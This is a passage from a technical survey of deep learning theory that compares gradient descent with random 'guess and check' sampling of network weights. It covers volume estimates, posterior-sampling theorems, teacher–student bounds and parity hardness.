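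This result supports the volume hypothesis, since good networks occupy most of the volume, but not the view that SGD works like a random sampler. If typical networks outperform those from SGD, the two methods find different functions, as they did in Peleg and Hein's experiments, but here random sampling does better. The exception for wide networks fits more easily with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD benefits from width and random sampling doesn't.

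Yang and colleagues looked at typical networks with a low training loss, while guess and check accepts any network with no training errors. A low loss requires correct labels and also wider margins or larger weights. This stricter condition may explain some of the conflict with Peleg and Hein.

### How the Wang–Landau algorithm works

Yang and colleagues' simulation is a variant of the Wang–Landau algorithm, which physicists devised to count how many arrangements of a system have each energy. The algorithm is easier to follow in the version that Pakman and colleagues applied to binary networks, where every weight is +1 or −1. Their base model has 75,958 weights, so there are $2^{75{,}958}$ possible networks, or about $10^{22{,}866}$.

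Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of these networks with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Among networks with no training errors, the value of $Q$ with the largest $g$ is the accuracy that guess and check would most often return. The algorithm estimates $g$ with a random walk that learns to avoid the places it visits too often:

1. Set the estimate of $g$ to 1 for every combination of accuracies, and start from some network.
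2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (usually between three and nine in these experiments) and measure the new accuracies, $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Move to the new network with probability $\min\!\left(1, \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right)$. Otherwise stay at the old one.
4. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the current combination by a factor $f$, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to the count of visits to that combination.
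5. When all combinations have similar counts, for instance when the lowest is at least 80% of the average, reset the counts and replace $f$ with its square root. Stop when $f$ is very close to 1.

Suppose one combination contains 1,000 times as many networks as another. At first the walk enters the common one more often, because more flips lead there. But each visit raises the common combination's estimate, and step 3 then rejects more of the moves into it. The visits balance when its estimate is 1,000 times the other's, because moves into it from the rare combination then come up 1,000 times as often as moves back, but the walk accepts only one in 1,000 of them. The ratio of the estimates therefore equals the ratio of the volumes, so the walk can compare a very rare kind of network with a common one without having to find the rare kind by chance.

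The smaller values of $f$ refine the estimates. Pakman and colleagues stopped after the natural logarithm of $f$ fell from 1 to $2^{-17}$, which makes $f$ about 1.0000076. Every step requires testing a network on all 10,000 images, so they ran four or six walks in parallel. Each walk covered a different range of accuracies that overlapped with its neighbours' ranges, and neighbouring walks occasionally swapped networks. The longest run took 645 hours, nearly four weeks.

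To keep even this manageable, they considered only networks with at most five training errors, and only a ten-point range of test accuracy around the peak. They found the right range by trial and error.

### The gap at 30, 300 and 600 images

Pakman and colleagues used the method to test whether the conflicting results came from different amounts of training data. Peleg and Hein had found a large advantage for SGD with up to 32 images, while Yang and colleagues had worked in what Pakman and colleagues call a "high sample regime". Pakman and colleagues therefore used training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, with all ten classes of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They tested a base model with one convolutional layer, a deeper model with two, and a wider model with twice as many units in its middle layer.

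Gradient methods make small changes to parameters, which isn't possible when a weight can only be +1 or −1. Pakman and colleagues trained their networks with BinaryConnect, which keeps an adjustable real number behind each weight and uses only its sign to compute the output. They ran it with small batches (SGD) and with the whole training set at each step (full-batch gradient descent). The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy each method gained over random sampling.

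| Data and model | Full batch, 30 images | Full batch, 300 | Full batch, 600 | SGD, 30 images | SGD, 300 | SGD, 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
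| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

The gap shrinks sharply between 30 and 300 images in every row. Between 300 and 600 images, three of the six SGD gaps rise slightly, and the full-batch gap for the deeper MNIST model rises by 4.3 points. These rises are small compared with the variation between training runs (one standard figure for SGD is plus or minus five points), but so are several of the falls. No gap closes, and at 600 images the base model on MNIST still scores 75.0% with random sampling, compared with 88.5% with full-batch gradient descent.

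Some narrowing of the accuracy gap is unavoidable as both methods improve, but the ratio of their errors does not always fall. For the base model on MNIST, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rises between 30 and 600 images for the other two MNIST models, although it falls for all three models on Fashion-MNIST. For the base model on Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent scores 76.5% with 300 images and 76.4% with 600, so the gap narrows there because only random sampling improves. That may have as much to do with how well the training was tuned as with volume.

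Small-batch noise doesn't seem to explain the advantage of gradient methods in these experiments. Full-batch gradient descent, which has no such noise, was more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

With more data, the peaks in the volume estimates also became narrower, so two random networks that fit 600 images are more likely to have similar test accuracy than two that fit 30. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase. This is a reasonable reading of the change from 30 to 300 images, and it is consistent with the close match that Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000. But 600 images is far fewer than 10,000, and the two studies differ in many other ways, including their networks and the number of classes.

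The amount of data explains the dispute with Yang and colleagues less convincingly. They used between 40 and 2,500 training examples, and only 250 for MNIST. Pakman and colleagues used a similar number for MNIST, 300, and still found gaps of 6.5 to 16.6 points. Something else must explain the difference, possibly the binary weights or the requirement of a low loss instead of zero errors.

The effects of width and depth also differ across the studies. Greater width raised the accuracy of random binary networks in five of the six comparisons, by up to 2.4 points, whereas Peleg and Hein found that width had almost no effect. Greater depth raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. Pakman and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular networks and datasets.

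### The probability of drawing a trained language model

All these networks are tiny by current standards. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes a method that works on larger ones because it starts from an already trained network. It estimates the network's local volume, the probability that randomly drawn parameters would land in the region around it where networks behave almost identically.

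To find the edge of this region, they move away from the trained parameters in a straight line until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. Their usual cutoff is 0.01 nats, roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. If $r(u)$ is the distance to the edge in direction $u$, and the network has $n$ parameters, the ordinary volume of the region is

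$$V = V_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[r(u)^n\big],$$

where $V_1$ is the volume of an $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1 and the average runs over all directions. In two dimensions this is just π times the average squared radius.

The difficulty comes from the power $n$. With a million parameters, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about $10^{4{,}321}$ times as much to the average. A few rare, long directions therefore account for nearly all of the volume, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose report that this simple estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too low. They improve it by sampling more often in directions where the predictions change slowly, then correcting for the uneven sampling. They identify these directions from records that the Adam optimiser keeps during training. The method gives the right answer on average,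 so the chance that an estimate is ten or more times the true volume is at most one in ten. When two versions of the estimate disagree, the larger is therefore probably closer to the truth.

The region is unbounded in some directions. If a pixel is blank in every test image, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing the predictions, so the region has infinite volume. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by weighting each point by the distribution used to initialize the network's parameters, which turns the volume into a probability.

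For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, they estimate this probability as

$$\frac{1}{10^{3.6\times 10^8}},$$

or one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. That is close to 12 decimal digits for each parameter. The true value could be much higher, and Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are. The figure also leaves out matching networks elsewhere in parameter space, such as copies with their units in a different order, and different networks that predict text equally well. Reordering adds little: a layer of 1,000 units has about $10^{2{,}568}$ possible orders, which barely dents an exponent of 360 million. Nobody knows how much volume the other good networks occupy. But they would have to be more probable by hundreds of millions of orders of magnitude before guess and check could find one, and Pythia 31M is a very small language model.

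Scherlis and Belrose also distinguish a strong version of the volume hypothesis from a more modest one. In the strong version, training samples networks exactly in proportion to the posterior, which they think is probably false for real networks. In a valley of the loss landscape that is steep in one direction and shallow in another, gradient descent approaches the bottom much faster along the steep direction, so its end points don't spread out as the posterior would. In the modest version, which applies only between valleys, or basins, the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's total volume under the starting distribution, even if training reaches some points within it more often than others.

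Scherlis and Belrose tested a consequence of the volume hypothesis on an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters. They trained one copy normally on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" another by rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network fitted its ordinary training data but generalised worse, and its estimated local volume was smaller, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the experiment doesn't measure how often SGD ends in either region. As a more direct test, they suggest estimating the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, since that volume is almost exactly the optimiser probability.

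Pakman and colleagues object to every version of the claim that volume is a basic explanation of generalisation. Whether a network generalises well depends on the test data, so no region of parameter space generalises well independently of that data. They argue that simplicity bias is more fundamental, because it depends only on the architecture and the parameter distribution. On this view, good solutions occupy a large volume when the target has the kind of simplicity the network is biased towards.

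### Guessing near weights that training has already found

Random guessing does work on large language models if one starts in the right place. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, took models that had already learned from large amounts of text and added a little random noise to all their weights. For a model with weights $\theta$ and a score $s$ on some task, they define the solution density as the probability that the noise raises the score by at least $m$:

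$$\delta(m) = \Pr\big[s(\theta+\varepsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

With $\sigma = 0.005$, the density rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Gan and Isola turned this into a training method that tries a few thousand random changes, keeps the best 50 and chooses each answer by a vote among them. With equal training computation, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods on tasks such as arithmetic puzzles and programming. However, it needs 50 times the computation to produce an answer.

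Part of the improvement was superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 19.0 percentage points from questions it had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong.

These experiments sample weights from a bell curve centred on those that gradient descent found, so they measure how common good solutions are near those weights, not under the prior $P(f)$. When Gan and Isola applied the same method to untrained models, performance stayed near zero at every model size they tried. In a much smaller network that predicts the next value of a curve, random changes to the weights were useful only after training on several kinds of curve. Without that training, they barely altered the network's predictions.

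The successful guesses also differed from one another. Those that helped most with one task often hurt performance on others, and this specialisation increased with model size. Even a small neighbourhood around one trained network therefore contains many functions, and a high density of solutions to a task doesn't mean those solutions agree.

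## When do gradient descent and random sampling provably agree or differ?

For linear models with squared loss, gradient descent can sample the posterior exactly. A linear model outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or of fixed features computed from them. Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented the result at the 2017 workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) states it for noiseless labels and models with more weights than training examples. In that setting, if we draw the starting weights from a Gaussian prior and run gradient descent until it converges, the final weights are a sample from the posterior.

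### Two weights and one equation

Suppose a model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, the input (1, 1) with target 2. The model fits this example when $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, a line in the plane of possible weights. Both starting weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

The squared loss is $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, and its slope is the same for both weights. Every step of gradient descent therefore changes them by the same amount, and their difference never changes. Training ends at the point on the line that has the starting difference:

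$$(w_1, w_2) = (1,1) + t\,(1,-1), \qquad t = \frac{w_1(0)-w_2(0)}{2}.$$

For example, training that starts at (0.5, −0.3) ends at (1.4, 0.6). Since the starting weights are independent with variance 1, $t$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ½.

Guess and check would accept draws very close to the line. Their density along it is proportional to the prior density,

$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\left[(1+t)^2+(1-t)^2\right]\right) = \exp(-1-t^2),$$

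which is again a bell curve in $t$ with mean 0 and variance ½. The two methods therefore give the same distribution over weights, and so over functions. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) writes the general case in the same way, as a draw from the prior plus a correction that makes it fit the data.

If gradient descent starts from zero instead, $t$ is always 0, so training returns (1, 1). The trained model predicts 1 for the new input (1, 0), while a posterior sample predicts $1+t$, which is below zero 8% of the time.

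The agreement also requires the step sizes to match the prior. Suppose $w_1$ starts with variance 4 and $w_2$ with variance 1. Large values of $w_1$ are then more common, so $w_1$ accounts for more of the target in the posterior, whose average is (1.6, 0.4). Gradient descent still changes both weights equally, so its average is (1, 1). Making the steps for $w_1$ four times as large restores the exact match.

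### Infinitely wide networks

With squared loss and suitably scaled learning rates, an infinitely wide network also trains like a linear model, because each parameter barely moves. Suppose there is one training input $x'$ with target $y$. If $f_0$ is the network's output before training, its output on a new input $x$ after training is

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + r\,\big(y - f_0(x')\big),$$

where $r$ measures how much a change in the output for $x'$ carries over to $x$. A posterior sample has the same form, but its $r$ must come from the covariances of random networks. When gradient descent trains every layer, $r$ comes from the neural tangent kernel, which is generally different.

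For example, suppose that in random networks the two outputs each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, and that $r$ is 0.7 under gradient descent. If the target is 1, the output on $x$ is positive in 98% of posterior samples and 93% of trained networks, so the two methods usually agree on the label even though their output distributions differ.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) describes two ways to get exact posterior samples. One is to train only the last layer, which makes the two values of $r$ equal but leaves the earlier layers random. The other is to train every layer and add a fixed random function to each network's output. The trained networks are then posterior samples under the prior defined by the neural tangent kernel, not the prior $P(f)$ of ordinary random networks. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*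 (2021) likewise treats exact Bayesian inference as a very special case of gradient-based training that requires particular settings.

No exact theorem covers the close match that Mingard and colleagues found, because they trained every layer. Theory for infinitely wide networks is consistent with a close match but does not explain why there should be one.

### Adding the right noise

Langevin dynamics is a modified form of gradient descent that reaches the posterior from any start, given enough time. At each step, it moves downhill and adds fresh Gaussian noise $\xi$ of equal strength in every direction:

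$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla U(\theta) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi, \qquad U(\theta) = \frac{L(\theta)}{T} - \ln p(\theta).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ is the loss, $p$ is the prior density, and the temperature $T$ sets how much loss to tolerate. For very small steps, the long-run probability of being near $\theta$ is proportional to $e^{-U(\theta)} = p(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)/T}$. At a low temperature, this distribution is close to the one that guess and check produces with a strict limit on the loss.

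In the model with two weights, Langevin dynamics can reach the right distribution even when it starts from zero. The noise pushes the weights along the line $w_1+w_2=2$, while the prior term pulls them back towards (1, 1). The variance of $t$ settles at ½.

In a large network this could take far too long. To get from one low-loss region to another, the parameters may have to cross a barrier where $U$ is high, and the typical crossing time grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Raising the barrier by 10 multiplies that time by about 22,000.

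Batch noise in SGD, by contrast, vanishes once the model fits every target exactly, because each example's gradient is then zero. SGD therefore stops at the first such point it reaches. With a single training example, there is no choice of batch and so no batch noise, and SGD never moves along the line.

When the model can't fit all the data, the batch noise in SGD persists, but it has the wrong shape for sampling from the posterior. Suppose a valley in the loss landscape is 100 times as curved in one direction as in another. The posterior is then a tenth as wide in the more curved direction. If the variance of the batch noise is proportional to the curvature, a common approximation, SGD spreads out equally in both directions. Franzese, Candela and colleagues (2020), in *Isotropic SGD*, propose equalising the noise across directions as a practical way to sample from the posterior.

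Most of Mingard and colleagues' runs stopped at the first perfect fit, long before training reached its long-run distribution. The theory of Langevin dynamics therefore can't account for their results, even if the noise has the right shape, which leaves only their heuristic argument about basin sizes.

### Wide matrix factorisations

Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check can fail where gradient descent succeeds. They studied matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network that must reconstruct a hidden matrix (a table of numbers) from a limited set of measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. In the simplest case, each measurement reveals a single entry, and the network must predict the entries that were not measured.

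This is possible only if the entries follow a pattern, which here is low rank. In a rank-one matrix, each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, as in a multiplication table. If the top row of a two-by-two rank-one matrix is 2, 3 and the bottom row starts with 4, the missing entry must be 6.

The model builds its matrix from $d$ weight matrices, with an activation function $\sigma$ between them:

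$$W = W_d\,\sigma\big(W_{d-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1)\big).$$

The depth $d$ is the number of weight matrices, and the width $k$ is the size of the inner ones. The width is always large enough for the model to represent any matrix, so the architecture doesn't force the answer to have low rank. Guess and check here accepts any draw of the weights whose average squared error on the measurements is below a fixed threshold.

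As the width $k$ grows, guess and check becomes no better than drawing one set of weights without using the data. The proof treats each column of $W$ as the output of an ordinary network and shows that the entries approach independent Gaussian variables. In the limit, knowing some entries gives no information about the others, so fitting the measurements doesn't help predict anything else. For Gaussian weights, the advantage of guess and check over a single random draw shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

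The theorem requires an activation with $\sigma(-z) = -\sigma(z)$, such as tanh or no activation. It doesn't cover ReLUs, because a ReLU's output is never negative, which keeps entries in the same row correlated however wide the network is.

For gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues. It applies to two-layer networks without an activation, when the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. If the starting weights are small enough, gradient descent reaches a low error on new measurements, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Alexander and colleagues combine the two theorems to conclude that gradient descent is provably better than random sampling in these cases, and they believe this is the first such proof.

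But the two theorems use different distributions of weights. The result for guess and check fixes the scale of the weights as the width grows, apart from the usual correction for layer size. The result for gradient descent requires a starting variance that shrinks in proportion to $k^{-13.5}$, so making the network ten times as wide cuts the permitted variance by a factor of about 30 trillion. If guess and check also drew such tiny weights, almost every draw would be too small to fit the measurements, and the rare successes would tend to have the smallest weights that fit. In a two-layer linear model, small weights favour low-rank matrices, so guess and check might generalise well too. The theorems therefore do not show how much of the advantage comes from gradient descent and how much from its tiny starting weights.

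### Deep matrix factorisations

Greater depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that as the number of layers $d$ grows, the probability that guess and check generalises badly falls at least as fast as $1/d$. The theorem assumes a linear model, a target of rank one and size one, and Gaussian weights rescaled so that the product of all the layers also has size one.

This happens because multiplying many random matrices together gives a matrix close to rank one. Each multiplication stretches some directions more than others, and the differences compound. If every layer stretched one direction twice as much as another, the ratio after ten layers would be 1,024 to 1. Nearly every random deep network is therefore close to rank one, like the target, and a matrix of nearly rank one that fits the measurements must be close to the target. The theorem doesn't cover targets of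 higher rank, for which a strong preference for rank one could be harmful.

Experiments on five-by-five matrices with 15 measurements agreed with both theorems. Guess and check fell to chance performance as width increased, and approached the performance of gradient descent as depth increased to ten layers. The pattern also held for leaky ReLUs, which let through a fraction of each negative value, although gradient descent did worse with them.

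These theorems don't explain the results of Peleg and Hein's experiments on image classifiers, where guess and check was largely unaffected by width and got worse with depth. The width theorem also fixes the error threshold in advance, so guess and check might still work at any given width if the threshold were strict enough.

### When a small network generates the labels

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that guess and check generalises if a small network could have produced the labels. They call that network the teacher and the larger, randomly drawn one the student. Let $\tilde p$ be the probability that a random student computes the same function as the teacher. If the number of training examples $N$ exceeds

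$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\tilde p} + 3\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}{\epsilon},$$

then the student that guess and check returns has an error below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

We can see why by imagining that all the candidate networks are drawn before we look at the data. One of the first $1/\tilde p$ or so will probably match the teacher, so the search will probably end by then. A candidate with an error of $\epsilon$ or more fits all $N$ examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon N}$. The expected number of such candidates that fit all the examples, among the first $1/\tilde p$ or so, is therefore less than about $e^{-\epsilon N}/\tilde p$. This is small once $N$ is well above $\ln(1/\tilde p)/\epsilon$.

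The logarithm makes this useful even when $\tilde p$ is tiny. If one student in $10^{100}$ matches the teacher, about 4,900 examples are enough for an error below 5% with 99% confidence.

To estimate $\tilde p$, Buzaglo and colleagues count the students that contain a copy of the teacher. Each weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, with equal probability. In a network with one middle layer and no bias terms, a student matches the teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's weights and all its other units have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can then take any value, because they don't affect the output. With $d_0$ inputs, $d^*$ middle units in the teacher and $d$ in the student, the copy fixes $d_0d^* + d$ weights, so

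$$\tilde p \ge Q^{-(d_0 d^* + d)}.$$

The table applies this to a task with 10 inputs, a teacher with 3 middle units and 16 possible values for each weight. It gives the number of examples that guarantees an error below 5% with 99% confidence. The last column uses the standard bound, which counts every possible student.

| Middle units in student | Weights in student | Weights the copy fixes | Examples needed, with teacher | Examples needed, standard bound |
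|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 40 | 2,500 | 6,200 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 130 | 7,500 | 61,000 |
| 1,000 | 11,000 | 1,030 | 57,000 | 610,000 |

Each extra unit in the student adds 11 weights, but only one of them has to take a particular value. This is why a uniform distribution over weights strongly favors functions that small networks can compute. In deeper networks, the bound depends on the product of the teacher's and student's widths. It improves if each unit has its own scaling parameter, because setting that one parameter to zero switches off the whole unit.

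The number of examples the guarantee requires still grows with the student's width, so for a fixed training set the guarantee no longer applies once the network is wide enough. The guarantee is therefore compatible with the failure of guess and check in wide matrix factorisations.

Nobody knows whether real datasets have such small teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would match the error of ResNet18, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs only if the teacher had about 241,000 parameters, with an eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet18. They acknowledge that they can't check whether such a network exists, since training might fail to find it even if it does.

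The theorem also limits how much of the fitting volume can consist of networks that generalise badly. For the student with 100 middle units and 60,000 examples, networks with an error above 5% almost certainly make up less than one part in $10^{190}$ of that volume. An optimiser that generalised badly on this task would have to land in that region far more often than random sampling would. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't describe any optimiser.

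### Deep lifts

When weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability of drawing an exact copy of the teacher is zero. Buzaglo and colleagues handled continuous weights only for two-layer networks, with an assumption about how far the training data lie from the teacher's boundaries. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the argument to ReLU networks of any depth. In the subtitle, Madhow and Wang write that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer". This optimiser uses guess and check to draw uniformly from all the parameter settings between $-M$ and $M$ whose outputs are within a tolerance $\tau$ of every training label, without improving the parameters step by step.

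They assume that a small ReLU network, with width $w$ and depth $d$, approximates the target to within $\tau/2$ on all inputs. The large network has width $W$ and depth $D$, and there are $n$ training examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the randomly drawn network is off by more than $\tau$ is at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The large network has roughly $W^2D$ parameters, so the bound replaces one factor of $W$ with the much smaller $wd$. It holds for every small network that approximates the target, so the best one sets the rate, even though the learner doesn't know that network's size.

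The proof builds many large networks, called deep lifts, around the small one. Some units copy the small network's weights, but each weight can vary within a narrow interval. The spare units have strongly negative biases and near-zero incoming weights from the copied units, so their ReLUs stay at zero. Their outgoing weights can then take any value between $-M$ and $M$. Madhow and Wang show that these lifts fill a far larger volume than the badly generalising networks that fit the data. The factor $d$ appears because small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer, so a deeper small network may need narrower intervals.

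Madhow and Wang also allow some labels to be wrong. If an adversary changes $m$ of them by a limited amount, the bound becomes about $W(wD+m)d/n$, even though the drawn network must fit the wrong labels too. The proof adds a narrow spike to the small network at each wrong label, so that a fairly small network fits every label and is still right almost everywhere else. This is broadly consistent with how well random sampling did when Mingard and colleagues randomised a fifth of the labels. But the guarantee is weak when a constant share of labels is wrong, because the bound is then roughly the width times that share. With a width of 100 and 1% of labels wrong, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

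Both this proof and the one by Buzaglo and colleagues use copies of a small network to show that good solutions occupy at least a certain volume. Neither shows that a typical draw contains such a copy, so most of the networks that generalise could compute nearly the same function in some other way. The proofs also don't cover gradient descent, which Madhow and Wang left out to isolate what the architecture contributes.

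### Parity

Some functions are easy for a network to represent but very hard for gradient descent to find. The standard example is parity, which takes $n$ binary inputs and outputs 1 if an odd number of the inputs in a hidden subset are 1, and −1 otherwise. XOR is the parity of two inputs.

Network A, which computed XOR by counting, extends easily to larger subsets. If $s$ is the number of ones in the subset, the sum

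$$\mathrm{relu}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{relu}(s-2) - \cdots$$

alternates between 0 and 1 as $s$ increases. One middle unit for each input in the subset is therefore enough.

The difficulty for gradient descent is that the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is the right one. Write $\chi_A$ for the parity of subset $A$, and $g$ for the rate at which the network's output changes with one of its parameters. With squared loss averaged over all inputs, the only part of the gradient that depends on $A$ is the average of $\chi_A\,g$, up to a constant factor. Any two different parities agree on exactly half the inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and it follows that

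$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_A \big(\mathbb{E}[\chi_A\, g]\big)^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}{2^n}.$$

The left side is the average squared signal over all $2^n$ subsets, so for a typical subset the signal is about $2^{-n/2}$ times the size of $g$. That is about 3 parts in 100 million with 50 inputs, and about 1 part in $10^{15}$ with 100 inputs, which is close to the rounding error of standard computer arithmetic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah prove a general bound of this kind in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017).

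If rounding or noise hides the signal and gradient descent runs for fewer than exponentially many steps, it takes practically the same path for almost every subset and ends at practically the same network. That network can be nearly right for at most one parity, because any two parities disagree on half the inputs. The argument holds for any architecture and starting distribution that don't depend on the hidden subset.

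Guess and check doesn't have this problem. Suppose there are 50 inputs, the student has 1,000 middle units, and each weight is a whole number from −64 to 63. Any parity of these inputs needs a teacher with at most 50 middle units, so Buzaglo and colleagues' bound applies. About 345,000 random examples, out of roughly $10^{15}$ possible inputs, are enough for guess and check to return a network with an error below 5%, with 99% confidence. Nearly all the posterior probability is then on functions close to the right parity, but their optimiser probability is close to zero. Gradient descent typically fails to fit the examples or, in a large enough network, memorises them and gets only about half of new inputs right.

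However, the expected number of draws could be as high as $10^{7{,}483}$. Guess and check can do so much better in theory because the bound counts training examples, not search time.

The hardness result has limits. If the subset is known to have only three of the 50 inputs, there are 19,600 candidates instead of $10^{15}$, and the typical signal is about 1 part in 140, which gradient descent can detect. The result also requires that gradients be averaged over all inputs and computed with limited accuracy. Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that SGD on single examples, with precise enough arithmetic, can learn anything that an efficient algorithm can learn, including parities. But they used specially constructed networks whose starting weights make SGD carry out another algorithm. In ordinary training on 345,000 examples, with all $10^{15}$ candidates possible, the sampling noise in the gradient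 is tens of thousands of times larger than the signal.

Other large families of uncorrelated functions, such as waves of unknown high frequency, are hard for the same reason. Functions built from ciphers are harder still, because no efficient algorithm can distinguish their outputs from random ones if the ciphers are secure. Guess and check would still generalise on these functions from a manageable number of examples, because fairly small networks can compute them. So if the ciphers are secure, no efficient training method can match the posterior on every task that a network can represent.

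## Does agreement between the two methods show that the task fixed the algorithm?

When gradient descent and random sampling find the same functions, their agreement does not show that the task fixed the algorithm. They could agree because of something other than the task that both methods share. Researchers also checked the agreement on only some inputs, and networks can compute the same function in more than one way.

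### What the two methods share

Mingard and colleagues used the same architecture and nearly the same parameter distribution for SGD and random sampling. (The fully connected networks started training with all biases at zero, while the Gaussian process assumed small random ones.) If an architecture makes some function likely, it will tend to do so under both methods, whether or not the task requires that function.

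The single unit trained on two labels is an extreme case. Neither gradient descent nor guess and check ever returns XOR, even though XOR fits both labels. The two methods agree perfectly about XOR because the unit's architecture excludes it. A network with a middle layer could learn it from the same data.

Mingard and colleagues attribute the agreement to the parameter-function map, which exists before anyone chooses a task. The match between SGD and random sampling is evidence that the search method matters little, but it doesn't show whether training a different architecture would produce the same functions.

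To find out whether the task fixed the algorithm, researchers would have to keep the task the same and compare architectures and parameter distributions that are as different as possible. The experiments on Fashion-MNIST come close to this test. A fully connected network and two convolutional networks trained with Adam all had average errors close to 2%. But Mingard and colleagues compared each network with its own posterior, not with the other networks. The similar errors don't show whether the three networks misclassified the same images.

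Comparing the probabilities of whole functions takes up to a million training runs per network, but a simpler test would need far fewer. It would measure how often trained networks of each architecture misclassify each test image. A thousand runs would measure an error rate of 10% to within about one percentage point. If a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a learner that isn't a neural network all misclassified the same images at similar rates, the data would be the most likely explanation for the agreement between SGD and random sampling. If the hard images differed between architectures while the two methods still matched within each one, the most likely explanation would be the architecture.

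The training set in such a test shouldn't be too large, because any two successful learners look alike once they have enough data. The architectures should also differ in their simplicity bias, which most popular designs share. In one such experiment, a small tanh network learned different functions from the same labels when its random weights were large enough to make it chaotic, so the labels alone did not determine what it learned. The chaotic version could fairly be excluded because nobody would use it in practice, but the claim would then be about a task combined with a class of sensible architectures, and anyone making it would need to specify the class.

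### From 100 images to 10,000

On MNIST, a few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, but the test set had only 100 images. Mingard and colleagues note that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of runs needed for similar results, so an experiment that took a million runs with 100 images would take a trillion with 200. They suggest estimating the probabilities of longer labellings by multiplying probabilities instead, since mistakes on different images are roughly independent.

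The same idea gives a rough count of the likely functions on a larger test set. Suppose that about 30 labellings carry most of the probability for any group of 100 images. If we divide 10,000 images into 100 such groups, and the groups are independent, the number of likely combinations is

$$30^{100} \approx 10^{148}.$$

There are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible labellings, or about $10^{3{,}010}$. Only about one in $10^{2{,}863}$ of them is likely, which is an extremely strong bias, but that still leaves about $10^{147}$ likely labellings.

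This calculation is only an illustration. It takes "a few tens" to mean 30, but 10 would give $10^{100}$ and 50 would give $10^{170}$. It also assumes that the other 99 groups are about as hard as the one Mingard and colleagues used. Groups do vary, since their second set of 100 images had a noticeably more probable error-free labelling. If the 30 labellings hold 90% of the probability in each group, all their combinations together hold only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, and rarer labellings would have to make up the rest. But the 30 labellings aren't equally likely, which reduces the number that matter.

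A made-up test set avoids these last two problems. Suppose that in every 100 images, trained networks always get 95 right and misclassify each of the other five 37.6% of the time, independently. The average error is then 1.88%, as it was for SGD in the main experiment. With 100 images, only 32 labellings are possible. With 10,000 images, there are 500 hard ones, and nearly all the probability is spread over about $10^{144}$ labellings. The most likely labelling, with no errors, would turn up once in about $10^{102}$ runs.

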